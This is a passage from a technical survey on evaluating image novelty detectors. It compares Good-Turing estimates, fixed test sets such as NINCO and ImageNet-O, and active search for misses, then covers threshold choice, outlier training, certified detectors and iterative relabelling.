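The estimate is slightly too high on average, because it describes a surprise after 999 draws rather than 1,000, but the difference is at most $1/n$. Its random error matters more. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that the mean squared error is approximately

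$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{2f_2}{n} + \frac{f_1}{n}\left(1-\frac{f_1}{n}\right)\right]$$

where $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice and both counts stand for their expected values. In this example $f_2 = 0$, so the typical error is about 0.2 percentage points, half as large as the estimate itself.

A guarantee that holds for any distribution is much weaker. A bound that Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2013), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, prove says that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

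$$U \le \frac{f_1}{n} + (1+\sqrt 2)\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

If 4 kinds of miss each appear once in 1,000 tests, the chance that the next test finds a new kind is at most 16.4%, at 95% confidence. The total miss rate gives a tighter limit here, because a new kind of miss is still a miss, and 30 misses in 1,000 tests put that rate below about 4%.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. It rises from 0.4% to 3% if the tester treats each of the 30 misses as its own kind, and falls to zero if she calls them all "things that aren't signs". She should therefore define the kinds before looking at the misses. Even experts can disagree about such groupings. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites a study in which taxonomists were right only 60% of the time when judging whether two photos showed the same species of bumblebee.

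### Undiscovered bugs in software

Böhme brought the Good-Turing estimate to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs software on many automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. A week without a crash doesn't prove that the software has no bugs. He compares the tester to an ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species remain unseen. In his main example, two inputs belong to the same species if they follow the same path through the program's code and either both crash it or both don't.

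He ran the fuzzer AFL on a library that decodes images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. Nothing had crashed, so a crash would also count as a new species, and the estimated chance of one could be no higher than that. After 24 hours the estimate had dropped to 0.8 in a million.

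Böhme also estimates how many species there are in total, including those not yet seen. If $S$ is the number found, a standard formula from ecology gives approximately

$$\hat S = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them seen exactly twice, and the estimated total was about 6,370. After a week, it had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408, so the earlier estimate was probably too high. Böhme stresses that such estimates cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate.

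Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same ratio to people who try software before its release. When each draw is a person's encounter with a defect, common defects count for more, and the share of encounters with defects seen only once estimates how often users will meet a defect that testing missed. A fuzzer's draws may not estimate this, because a fuzzer may constantly hit a bug that no person would ever trigger.

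The result requires independent draws from the people who will use the software and a record of every encounter with a bug. A public bug tracker is unsuitable because it lists most bugs once, however many people encountered them. For the ratio to describe all users, the number of draws must also include people who encountered no bug. The paper's synthetic tests leave these people out, because every draw produces one of 20 bugs.

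The ratio is conservative only on average, although Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call it a conservative upper bound. In their test with 20 equally common bugs and 25 draws, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true value was 27.7%, but the estimate was at or above the true value in only 53% of samples. An upper limit for a single sample needs an added margin for random error, as in Bubeck and colleagues' bound.

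They also argue that the bound covers defects hidden behind other defects, since a user can't reach the hidden one without passing the first. This holds for the software as tested. But if developers fix a common defect that blocked part of the program, the users it stopped can reach whatever lies behind it, and the old ratio doesn't bound the defects there.

Collecting the encounters is even harder for a novelty detector. Software can report crashes automatically, but a detector that misses a balloon gives no sign of the error. To find such misses, someone would have to label a random sample of the inputs the detector accepted.

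### Searches that learn from their finds

Good-Turing estimates require independent draws from one fixed distribution, but a good search deliberately avoids such draws. Suppose the tester who found four kinds of miss, once each, then tries ten similar images for each kind. If the detector misses some of each, no kind has a count of one, and the estimate drops from 0.4% to zero even though the 40 extra images provide no evidence that fewer kinds remain undiscovered.

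A search that avoids repeats makes the estimate too high. If it never returns to a known kind of blind spot, it finds each kind exactly once, and the estimate stays high even when nothing is left to find. Böhme says that his framework does not apply to software-testing tools designed to take a new path with every input.

AFL is a milder case. It keeps inputs that reach new paths and varies them, so one discovery makes related discoveries more likely. About six hours into Böhme's run, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at 3,000, then rose sharply. Estimates made just before the rise would have made the search look much closer to complete than it was. The distortion fades as discoveries become rare, because the fuzzer then keeps varying the same inputs. But *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites research on this kind of fuzzer showing that existing methods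 significantly underestimate the remaining risk.

There are several ways to correct for this:

- Ecologists who find a rare plant and then search the surrounding plots can weight each find by one over its probability of ending up in the sample. This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes developing similar corrections for software testing. It also suggests measuring the bias during the search, by predicting how many discoveries the next stage will produce and comparing the prediction with the result.
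- Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, analyse how the chance of finding a particular error grows during a search, and introduce two classes of estimators that allow for it.
- Bubeck and colleagues adapt only the choice of where to draw from. Their method has several fixed sources of test cases, keeps separate counts for each, and draws next from the source whose chance of a new find might plausibly be highest. The draws within each source remain independent.

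The last approach suits detectors well, because a tester could treat an affine generator, a GAN and a photo library as three sources. Each estimate would then apply to inputs from one source, not to inputs met on the road. A cruder option is to reserve part of the budget for random draws and exclude the search's findings from the estimate.

*Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) points out another gap between what testers estimate and what they want to know, which is the chance that the next input reveals a bug. That chance is at most the chance that the input runs new code, which is at most the average number of new pieces of code it runs. A tester who estimates only this average has an upper limit on the risk, and the limit may be far above the risk itself.

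### When nobody knows which novelties will come

Importance sampling needs the ratio $p/q$. Random sampling and Good-Turing estimates need draws from $p$ but not a formula for it. In the experiments above, $p$ was available because the researchers had built the simulator's distribution of starting conditions, or because they only wanted the average over a pool they already had.

For hazardous novelty, $p$ is unknown. The images a car recorded last summer are draws from last summer's distribution, so labeling 300 of them, or 3 million, puts no limit on the miss rate in the first snow of winter or in a town where all the shops have put up round logos. If logos go from 1% of the objects to 10%, the detector's 20% miss rate on them adds 2 percentage points to the total miss rate instead of 0.2.

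Without $p$, the misses that a search finds are compatible with any miss rate. The rate is 100% if the car meets only objects like one the detector is known to miss, and zero if it never meets such objects and the detector has no other blind spots. The misses found do prove that blind spots exist and that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst of them.

A tester can still measure the miss rate $m_k$ within each known kind of novelty and leave its frequency $\pi_k$ for someone else to judge:

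$$m = \sum_k \pi_k m_k$$

Each $m_k$ must be estimated from random examples of that kind, not from the ones the search picked because they fooled the detector. Suppose the detector misses 20% of logos and 60% of balloons. An engineer who is sure that logos will make up at most 2% of novel objects and balloons at most 1% can conclude that the two together add at most 1 percentage point to the overall miss rate. The sum omits any kind of object that nobody listed, and a Good-Turing estimate can't supply the missing term without draws from $p$.

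## Comparing active search with fixed test sets

An engineer has to choose a novelty detector without being able to sample the novel images it will encounter in the future. She can compare the candidates on a fixed set of novel images, or she can search for novel images that each one misses. Most published comparisons use fixed sets.

### Why researchers use fixed sets

Testing a detector on a fixed set takes little compute. NINCO, a set for testing detectors trained on ImageNet, has 5,879 images, while each of Yoon and colleagues' search tests scored 10 million. A fixed set also gives the same result every time and tests every detector on the same images.

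The result comes with a simple margin of error. If a detector misses a share $m$ of the images from some source, and the test set is a random sample of $n$ of them, the standard error of the measured miss rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt n}$$

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed test set of 655 novel images found among ImageNet's labelling errors. The standard error is at most 2 percentage points, so the measured miss rate is probably within 4 points of the true rate for images of that kind. The lowest score that an active search finds doesn't come with a comparable margin of error.

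Shared test sets also let researchers enforce common rules. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that supports 40 detection methods, keeps the novel images for training, tuning and testing strictly separate. It leaves out some older sets whose images contain obvious artefacts, because a detector can flag those images from the artefacts rather than the content.

The margin of error accounts only for chance in which images from one source end up in the set, not for the choice of source, which matters much more.

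### The best detector depends on the dataset

*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared detectors on 16 pairs of datasets, one familiar and one novel, using the same type of network and training procedure throughout. No detector beat any other on all 16 pairs. The Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on 12. When the researchers trained on a tenth of the familiar images, it beat ODIN on only 3, probably because it needs many images to estimate the spread of the features.

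Two small artificial examples show why no ranking of detectors can hold everywhere. Each has two familiar classes of points on a plane, separated by a border. In the first example, the novel points lie far from the border and from all the familiar points. The classifier is more confident about them than about any familiar point, so a detector based on its confidence gets an AUROC of 0, while one based on distance gets 1. In the second, the novel points lie close to the border, next to a few stray familiar points, and the confidence detector gets 1 while the distance detector gets 0.325.

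Recent detectors built on models that match images with words have the same problem. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* evaluates seven of them on 17 familiar datasets. Changing only the underlying model changed the winner in 7 of 13 settings, and these were mostly not close ties. In 33 of the 39 combinations of setting and model, the leader had an estimated probability above 95% of actually being the best. At a 5% false alarm rate, every detector missed more than 80% of the novel images on at least one familiar dataset.

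The paper traces the reversals to two kinds of evidence: how well an image matches its best class name, and how far that match stands out from the rest. The MaxLogit detector uses the strength of the match, while MCM uses only how far it stands out. When the familiar images were birds, MaxLogit missed about 2% of novel images and MCM missed 23%. On ImageNet, with 1,000 class names, MaxLogit missed 73% and MCM missed 60%. An engineer who relied on the ImageNet result to choose between them for a bird identifier would have picked the worse detector.

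Flagging an image when either kind of evidence looks unusual makes the choice of detector matter less. Across five detectors, this narrowed the range of average miss rates from 38–68% to 29–32%. A new test is still needed whenever the familiar data or the underlying model changes, as the paper also recommends.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the novelty

Some detectors have settings that engineers fit to examples of novel images. The usual check is to fit these settings on half of a novel dataset and test the detector on the other half. This shows whether the detector has memorised individual images, but not whether it has learned to recognise the dataset.

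*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* measures the difference by fitting the detector on all the novel datasets except one and testing it on the one left out. The table compares the resulting AUROC with that from the usual check, averaged over 6 networks for CIFAR-100 and 11 for ImageNet.

| What the detector fits to novel images | CIFAR-100, usual check | CIFAR-100, new dataset | ImageNet, usual check | ImageNet, new dataset |
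|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| One constant, tuned on a separate validation dataset | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| Weights on 13 summary statistics | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.921 | 0.902 |
| Weights on all the network's final features | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.989 | 0.917 |

On CIFAR-100, fitting all the features seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.14, but on a new dataset the detector's AUROC was 0.06 lower than that of a detector with nothing fitted. On ImageNet, about a quarter of the apparent gain remained. Tuning a single constant on a separate dataset did no harm but helped little.

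For a detector that weights features linearly, a formula predicts the loss. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement from the average familiar image to the average image of novel dataset $t$, measured in the network's features and adjusted for their spread. A detector fitted on dataset $t$ looks along $\Delta_t$. A detector fitted on the other datasets looks along their average displacement, at an angle $\theta_t$ to $\Delta_t$. The separation between familiar and novel scores, in standard deviations, is then smaller by

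$$\|\Delta_t\|\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

If all novel datasets lay in the same direction, the angle would be zero and there would be no loss. With a displacement of 2 standard deviations, the loss is 0.2 when the cosine of the angle is 0.9 and 1.2 when it is 0.4. Across 274 combinations of network and fitted features on ImageNet, the predicted and measured losses had almost the same ranking.

The angle is large when the detector's inputs show which familiar class an image resembles. Suppose the novel set contains only balloons, and balloons look like round no-entry signs. A fitted detector can then do well by flagging anything that looks like a no-entry sign, but it will fail on cats, which look like yield signs. Sorting the distances to the classes, which removes the information about which class is which, reduced the inflation of the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.178 to 0.057 with the same number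 of fitted weights.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, had proposed a similar safeguard. Their test uses a familiar dataset, a novel dataset for fitting the detector and choosing its threshold, and a second novel dataset for the test. A network trained directly to separate the first two datasets was almost perfect on other images from them, but its accuracy averaged 68% on the third, where guessing would give 50%. Even ODIN, the best method on larger images, averaged below 80%. Some of these errors may come from a threshold that didn't suit the third dataset.

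### Whether detectors measure novelty at all

Li and colleagues, who distinguished doubt about which label fits from doubt about whether any label fits, think results like these are unavoidable. They say nearly all detectors measure whether an input's features are unusual or whether the classifier is unsure, and neither is the same as novelty. If so, a high score on a test set shows only that the detector's measure usually agrees with novelty on that set.

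In one experiment, the Mahalanobis detector used only the features that best separated ImageNet from a particular novel dataset. This raised its AUROC on that dataset by more than 0.10 on average. But features chosen for one collection of new object classes made the detector worse at spotting textures and unfamiliar species. Choosing the right features would therefore require knowing in advance what kind of novelty the detector will face.

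Their conclusion that the whole approach is misguided goes further than the evidence, because a detector that measures something other than novelty can still be useful where the two usually coincide. The missing knowledge can also come from outside the classifier. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight models that match images with words, and gave each a list of names of things to treat as novel. With names that a GPT model had guessed, the models missed 58.6% of the 655 images on average. With the correct names, they missed 13.8%.

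Search results don't escape the problem either, since different searches also ranked Yoon and colleagues' detectors differently.

### Familiar objects in the novel set

A fixed test set can give misleading results even for its own kind of novelty, because some of its images may contain familiar objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues found such objects in the sets used with ImageNet. In random samples of 400 images, excluding unclear ones, 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species and 25.6% from Textures contained them.

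A detector that flags every novel image and has a 5% false alarm rate would accept 95% of familiar images. On Species, where 57% of the images are familiar, it would accept $0.57 \times 0.95$, or about 54%, of the images, and its measured miss rate would be 54%.

A better detector can also score worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photo of a flying fox with oranges in the background. ImageNet has a class for oranges but none for flying foxes. A strong network recognised the oranges with enough confidence for the detector to accept the photo, which the test counted as a miss. A weaker network classified the photo as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, so the detector flagged the photo, which the test counted as a success.

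Removing the contaminated images from the Species sample lowered the measured miss rate by 25.6 points for a detector based on softmax confidence and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis detector. The contamination had made the difference between the two detectors look smaller than it was.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to keep familiar objects out of the test images. They inspected every image themselves and removed any that contained or might contain one, which left 64 novel classes. NINCO's miss rate is therefore less affected by familiar objects than those of older test sets. But the three researchers didn't choose the classes at random, because there is no list of everything a detector might encounter, so the rate only applies to the classes they selected.

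The paper that introduced NINCO also presents simple artificial images that imitate problems such as a camera failure. Surprisingly many detectors had trouble with these images, particularly detectors that did well on natural photos. An engineer who tested only on NINCO would miss these failures.

### Sets made from one model's mistakes

Another way to make a fixed set harder is to keep only images that fooled a model. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built the best-known example for novelty detectors, ImageNet-O, in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They took a larger collection, ImageNet-22K, and removed every image in the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. They ran a common network, ResNet-50, on the rest and kept images that it confidently assigned to one of those classes. From these they picked 2,000 clear photos by hand.

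The filter used the same score as Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, so it selected that detector's misses. The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score 16.7% on this measure, because 2,000 of the 12,000 test images were novel. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, a larger version of the same design 18.0%, and a vision transformer 24.8%.

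Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the images reveal weaknesses shared by many networks, because the images also fool networks that weren't used to filter them. That is a good reason to take the images seriously. But we can't tell from the scores whether the transformer did better because it is a better basis for a detector or because it is less like ResNet-50.

A made-up example shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Detector A misses 10% of novel images, and the test set consists of exactly those images. The miss rate of any other detector on this set is the share of A's misses that it also misses:

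| Detector | Miss rate on all novel images | Share of its misses that A also misses | Miss rate on the filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| C | 5% | 80% | 40% |

B is the worst of the three detectors but ranks first. C is the best overall, but it looks much worse than B because A also misses most of the few cases that C misses.

Published results fit this pattern. *ViM* (2022) introduces a detector that combines the classifier's outputs with its internal features. On one network, ViM and softmax confidence had almost the same AUROC on photos of unfamiliar plants, 0.893 and 0.886. On ImageNet-O, ViM got 0.810 and softmax confidence only 0.561. The filter probably accounts for part of that gap. It can't account for all of it, because ViM also scored 0.13 higher on textures, which nobody had filtered in this way.

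Later researchers disagree about whether to keep using the set. Bitterwolf and colleagues found familiar objects in 20.2% of its images. The ImageNet test sets that *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* takes from OpenOOD v1.5 don't include it. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still calls it a valuable benchmark. The set is a reasonable source of hard cases for a detector unlike the one used to filter the images, but it is a poor way to compare softmax confidence with other methods.

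### The same dispute over language tests

Researchers have debated fixed test sets for longer in language-model testing than in novelty detection. On the web platform Dynabench, people try to write examples that fool a current model but not another person. *Dynabench: Rethinking Benchmarking in NLP* argues that models quickly reach top scores on fixed tests while still making simple mistakes, so tests should get harder as models improve.

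Bowman and Dahl (2021) object that a test made of one model's mistakes no longer represents the task, because it leaves out everything that model can already do, including abilities another model may lack. Low scores on such a test are guaranteed, so they are weak evidence of how good the models are.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered existing language tests with 18 models. Filtering with a stronger model lowered the other models' scores further. They also examined two test sets that people had written to fool particular models. Most models did worse on these, but the targeted models' scores fell disproportionately. Such a test would make a targeted model look worse than an equally good model that the writers had not targeted.

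Hendrycks and colleagues note that filters for language tests typically remove only the easiest examples, whereas their filter for ImageNet-O kept only the hardest. ImageNet-O therefore has no images of medium difficulty, on which two detectors might differ for reasons unrelated to ResNet-50.

A tester can avoid favouring one detector by running a new search against each, as Yoon and colleagues did, so that each is tested on images chosen to fool it. This is fair only if the search works equally well on every detector, and gradient masking, for example, can prevent that.

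### How fixed sets age

Rozumnyi and colleagues' results show how much fixed test sets of different ages and origins now differ in difficulty. They combined EVA02-L, the most accurate ImageNet classifier in their comparison, with 21 detectors. The table gives the lowest miss rate on each set at a 5% false alarm rate.

| Test set | Lowest miss rate |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
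| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-O | 18.0% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures are flattering, because the researchers picked the best detector separately for each set. An engineer would have to pick one in advance.

ImageNet-O may also have become easier simply because some networks were trained on its classes. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that it would be trivial for networks trained on the larger collection it came from. EVA02-L was trained on a version of that collection, so it may have learned these classes, and possibly these photos, with their correct labels. The classes still count as novel in the test because they are outside the final list of 1,000.

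The 65.0% needs similarly careful interpretation because Fi-ImageNet-1k is also a set of selected mistakes, though these were made by people. It consists of images in ImageNet's test data that had a familiar label but show something else, such as a fish called a Denison barb labelled as an electric ray. Two annotators examined each candidate, and a third joined them when they disagreed. More than half of the mislabelled objects are close relatives of the class on the label, such as a different breed. The training images probably contain similar errors, which would have taught the network to treat some of these objects as familiar.

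This result shows that a detector with a 17% miss rate on NINCO can have a much higher miss rate on carefully checked images from another source. It is not a reason to expect a detector to miss 65% of stray animals on a road.

### The two approaches side by side

| | Fixed test set | Active search |
|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | The miss rate on images like those in the set | An upper limit on the score of the worst miss in the search space |
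| How it errs | Too optimistic about harder or unrelated novelties; too pessimistic if the set contains familiar objects or only selected mistakes | Too optimistic about the worst miss if the search is weak; too pessimistic if someone reads its success rate as a miss rate |
| Cost | Labelling once, then a few thousand scores per detector | Up to millions of scores per detector, and people to check the finds |
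| Comparing detectors | Same images for all, but unfair if one detector's mistakes supplied them | Same rules for all, but the search may suit some detectors better |
| Ageing | Developers tune detectors to it, and its images end up in training data | Testers can repeat it for each new detector, though the generator and any saved finds still age |

A fixed test set works better when the engineer knows roughly what to expect. If stray animals are the main worry, testing on a few hundred random photos of animals on roads will rank the candidate detectors more reliably than a search that returns the strangest animal for each. Search is more useful when all the candidates do well on the fixed set, because it can still reveal, for example, that one of them accepts pink images.

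Neither advantage settles which test better predicts what happens when conditions change.

### A direct test of the two

None of the studies above used both active search and a fixed test set to forecast a detector's miss rate on a later, real shift and then compared the forecasts. Pröll and colleagues came fairly close. They found that artificial damage was a good guide to which detector settings would suit real damage, but they didn't search for the worst cases.

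*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 10 methods for predicting a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets with some kind of shift. Most of the methods worked well when the images were artificially corrupted, but they generally failed on natural shifts. Although these methods predict a classifier's accuracy rather than a detector's misses, a forecast of misses that works on artificially altered photos could also fail on natural shifts.

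A direct comparison could work as follows:

1. An independent group collects novel inputs from several real shifts that could cause harm, such as the first winter met by a sign classifier trained in summer. It decides in advance what counts as novel, checks the labels and keeps the data secret.
2. The group freezes several detectors and sets each threshold to give the same false alarm rate on familiar data.
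3. Two teams get the same budget, covering labels, computing and working time. One team builds or buys a fixed test set, and the other runs a search. Both know what the system does and where it will operate, but not which shifts the group has chosen.
4. For each detector, each team forecasts the miss rate on the hidden shift. It also gives an upper limit that it expects the true rate to exceed only 5% of the time.
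5. The group runs the detectors on the hidden data and scores the forecasts.

The fourth step is harder for the search team because its search doesn't produce an overall miss rate. To forecast one, the team would have to combine the miss rate within each blind spot with a guess at how common each will be, so the experiment would test the search and those guesses together. The other team could use the miss rate measured on its fixed set as its forecast, but it might do better by adjusting for how unusual the hidden shift is likely to be.

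The simplest score is the squared error $(\hat m - m)^2$, where $\hat m$ is the forecast and $m$ the measured miss rate. If a detector misses 20% of the winter images, a forecast of 5% scores 0.0225 and a forecast of 40% scores 0.04. The 5% forecast gets the better (lower) score, even though an engineer who believed it would be in more danger. The group should therefore also count how often the true rate exceeded each team's upper limit, and check whether the detector each team ranked first missed the least. If the hazard matters more than the average miss rate, the group can repeat the scoring with only the misses that would have led to a harmful action.

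A third forecast should take almost no work, such as predicting the average miss rate on earlier shifts for every detector. If neither team's forecast is more accurate than this one, it hardly matters which test predicts better.

The number of shifts matters more than the number of images in each. With 1,000 independent images, the standard error of a measured miss rate is at most 1.6 points, which is small compared with the differences between datasets. But either approach can win on a single shift by luck. If the two were equally good, each would win about half the time, so one would need to win on at least 15 of 20 independent shifts for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level.

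Researchers could first try a cheaper version with public data, such as the collections in ODP-Bench, which include wildlife photos from new camera locations and satellite images from different times and regions. But public images may already be in a pretrained network's training data, and the teams may know them, so good forecasts would be less convincing than good forecasts about data nobody had seen.

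## Using the misses: thresholds, retraining and testing again

An engineer can always make a detector flag a photo it missed by lowering the threshold to just below the photo's score, but the detector will then raise more false alarms.

MinRank, the number of familiar test images that score below the least suspicious find, shows how high the false alarm rate would have to go. With $n$ familiar images, flagging that find means a rate of

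$$1-\frac{\text{MinRank}}{n}$$

In the GAN search by Yoon and colleagues, the house-number image with the lowest novelty score from CSI still scored higher than 6,866 of 10,000 familiar images. This count is called the MinRank. To flag that image, CSI would also have to flag the other 3,134 familiar images, a false alarm rate of about 31%. ATOM's MinRank was 1,522, so its false alarm rate would be about 85%. The table gives the false alarm rate at which each detector would flag every novel image found.

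| Detector | House numbers, unaltered | House numbers, GAN search | Faces, unaltered | Faces, GAN search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 18% | 31% | 63% | 68% |
| ATOM | 38% | 85% | 25% | 88% |
| ACET | 66% | 87% | 52% | 71% |
| MD | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

### When a lower threshold is affordable

Few operators could accept a false alarm rate of 31%, but a much smaller change may catch most of the misses in a blind spot. Suppose one kind of novelty makes up a share $\pi$ of all inputs and nearly all the rest are familiar. A miss does harm $H$ on average, and a false alarm costs $C$. If a lower threshold cuts the miss rate on that kind by $\Delta m$ and raises the false alarm rate by $\Delta\alpha$, it is worthwhile when

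$$\pi\,\Delta m\,H > (1-\pi)\,\Delta\alpha\,C$$

For example, suppose one image in 1,000 is a shop logo, and lowering the threshold cuts the miss rate on logos from 20% to 5% but raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 7%. In a million images, the detector catches 150 more logos and raises about 20,000 more false alarms, or about 133 for each extra logo caught. The change is worth making if a miss can cause a crash and a false alarm only makes the car ignore one sign reading.

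Lowering CSI's threshold far enough to catch its worst house number is much harder to justify. If such an image turned up once in 10,000 inputs, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 31% would add about 2,600 false alarms for each one caught. The image may be far rarer, missing it may do no harm, and it may even be generator noise. A longer search could also have found a worse image, so a threshold based on the worst one found depends partly on how long the tester searched.

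It is better to collect random examples of the blind spot and measure how many the detector misses at each threshold. This doesn't work against an attacker, who can make an extreme image common by showing it to the camera every day.

If too many of the random examples still get through at the highest false alarm rate the operator can accept, the score itself has to change. MD, for example, scored one generated house number as more familiar than all but two of the 10,000 familiar images, so a threshold that caught it would also flag almost all the familiar images.

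### Training on novel images

One way to change the score is to train the classifier to be unsure about a collection of novel images. Most of these images add little to the training, because the detector already flags them. Outlier mining therefore scores a large batch of novel images with the current detector, trains the classifier on those with low novelty scores, and repeats this as the detector improves.

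ATOM combines mining with adversarial training, which also trains on images that an attack has altered. In the standard form that Sehwag and colleagues describe, the classifier minimises

$$\alpha\,\ell(x,y)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\tilde x,y)$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss, $\tilde x$ is the altered version of image $x$, $y$ is the correct label for both, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

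A novel image has no correct label among the familiar classes, so Sehwag and colleagues added a "background" class and counted any image the classifier put there as flagged. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way with 5,000 ImageNet images, about 0.4% of that collection. This cut the success rate of attacks on other ImageNet images from 44.9% to 7.4%. When they trained with 5,000 VOC12 photos instead, the success rate on ImageNet images was 15.8%, so some of the protection carried over to a different collection. Accuracy on unaltered familiar images fell by at most 1 percentage point when training used one novel collection and 3.1 points when it used four.

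These figures may understate the misses. An attack counted as successful only if the image received one particular familiar label, chosen at random. An image that received a different familiar label also got past the detector, but that attack counted as a failure.

Mining can select only from the images in the collection. In their paper on sharpness-aware defence, Li and colleagues tested ATOM with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and photos of food as the novel images. ATOM missed 24% of the food photos when they were unaltered and 66% under a PGD attack.

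### Generating the novel images

A generator can supply training images that nobody has collected. Dream-OOD, from Du's dissertation, first trains an image encoder so that its features match a text encoder's representation of the class names. It then picks points in that feature space where familiar images are unlikely, and a diffusion model turns them into images.

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, object that unlikely points need not lie near the borders between classes, where they expect training images to be most useful. Their method finds the borders with an attack on the features:

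1. Move the features $z$ of each familiar image in small steps that raise the classifier's loss, $z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_z \ell)$, and count the steps until the classifier changes its answer.
2. Keep the images that needed the fewest steps.
3. Push their features across the border and a few steps beyond it.
4. Turn the results into pictures with a diffusion model, and train the detector to flag them.

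With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, BOOD missed 10.7% of novel images at a 5% false alarm rate, averaged over five datasets, while Dream-OOD missed 40.3%. The gap was much smaller on a 100-class version of ImageNet, where BOOD missed 35.4% and Dream-OOD missed 38.8%. BOOD also missed 51.9% of the texture photos in that test, while a detector that uses no generated outliers and measures distance to the nearest training images missed only 12.9%.

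Crossing the border between "yield" and "stop" may produce an ordinary stop sign instead of something novel. The extra steps in step 3 are meant to prevent this, but a person should still check a sample of the pictures before the detector learns to flag them.

### Guarantees and smoothing

A certified detector comes with a proof that no change within a given budget can lower an image's novelty score below some value. The 2020 detector GOOD (not the diffusion method of the same name) gets such proofs from interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with the range it could take, then computes a range for each unit's output, layer by layer. If a unit computes $2a-b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1.

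At the last layer this gives a range for each $z_k$. Suppose there are ten signs and every $z_k$ must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The highest possible confidence is then

$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+9e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.23$$

The novelty score is at least 0.77, so a detector with a threshold of 0.30 will flag every altered version within the budget. A failed attack can't guarantee this, but the proof covers only that image and that budget. The ranges also tend to be too wide, because the calculation for each layer lets all its inputs take their worst values at once. The proof may therefore fail on an image even if the detector is safe on it.

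Smoothing offers no such proof in the form Stoica and colleagues use, but it works on an existing network without retraining. Their detector, ROSS, starts from the median score of 25 noisy copies, which a few badly misjudged copies can't move far, and rewards images whose scores vary little. In their notation higher scores mean more familiar, and the final score is

$$\min(c, m) + \max(0,\, m-c)\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{d}\right)$$

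Here $m$ is the median, $d$ measures the spread of the 25 scores, $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward, and $c$ is the level that 95% of familiar images exceed. With $c = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, an image with a median of 3 gets 4.0 if the spread is 0.05 and 3.1 if it is 0.5.

The reward never moves an image from one side of $c$ to the other, so if the threshold is exactly $c$, the detector misses the same images with or without the reward. In the CIFAR-100 tests on unaltered images, the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate was 69.5% either way. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 53.8% to 45.8%, perhaps because the threshold on the test images differed from $c$.

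More noise gives more protection but makes unaltered images harder to judge. These are the AUROCs for CIFAR-10, with novel images altered by up to 8 steps per pixel value:

| Noise level | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.505 |

At the highest noise level the attack does little damage, mostly because the detector already performs close to chance. Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1. Processing the 25 copies adds little time on a graphics card, taking about 11.4 milliseconds per image instead of 9.6.

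### Feeding confident mistakes back

An engineer can also give the mistakes their correct labels and retrain the classifier on them. Han, Dong and Demartini followed this process over many rounds in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021). Their classifier had learned to recognise birds, zebras and trains, but the test images also showed aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks.

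For each image the classifier labeled with confidence, the program made two lists of the most similar images, one based on the classifier's features and the other on the nouns in existing captions written by people. Where the lists overlapped least, the classifier's features probably did not match what people saw in the image. In each round, the program added the 100 images with the least overlap to the training set, with labels taken from the captions, and retrained the classifier.

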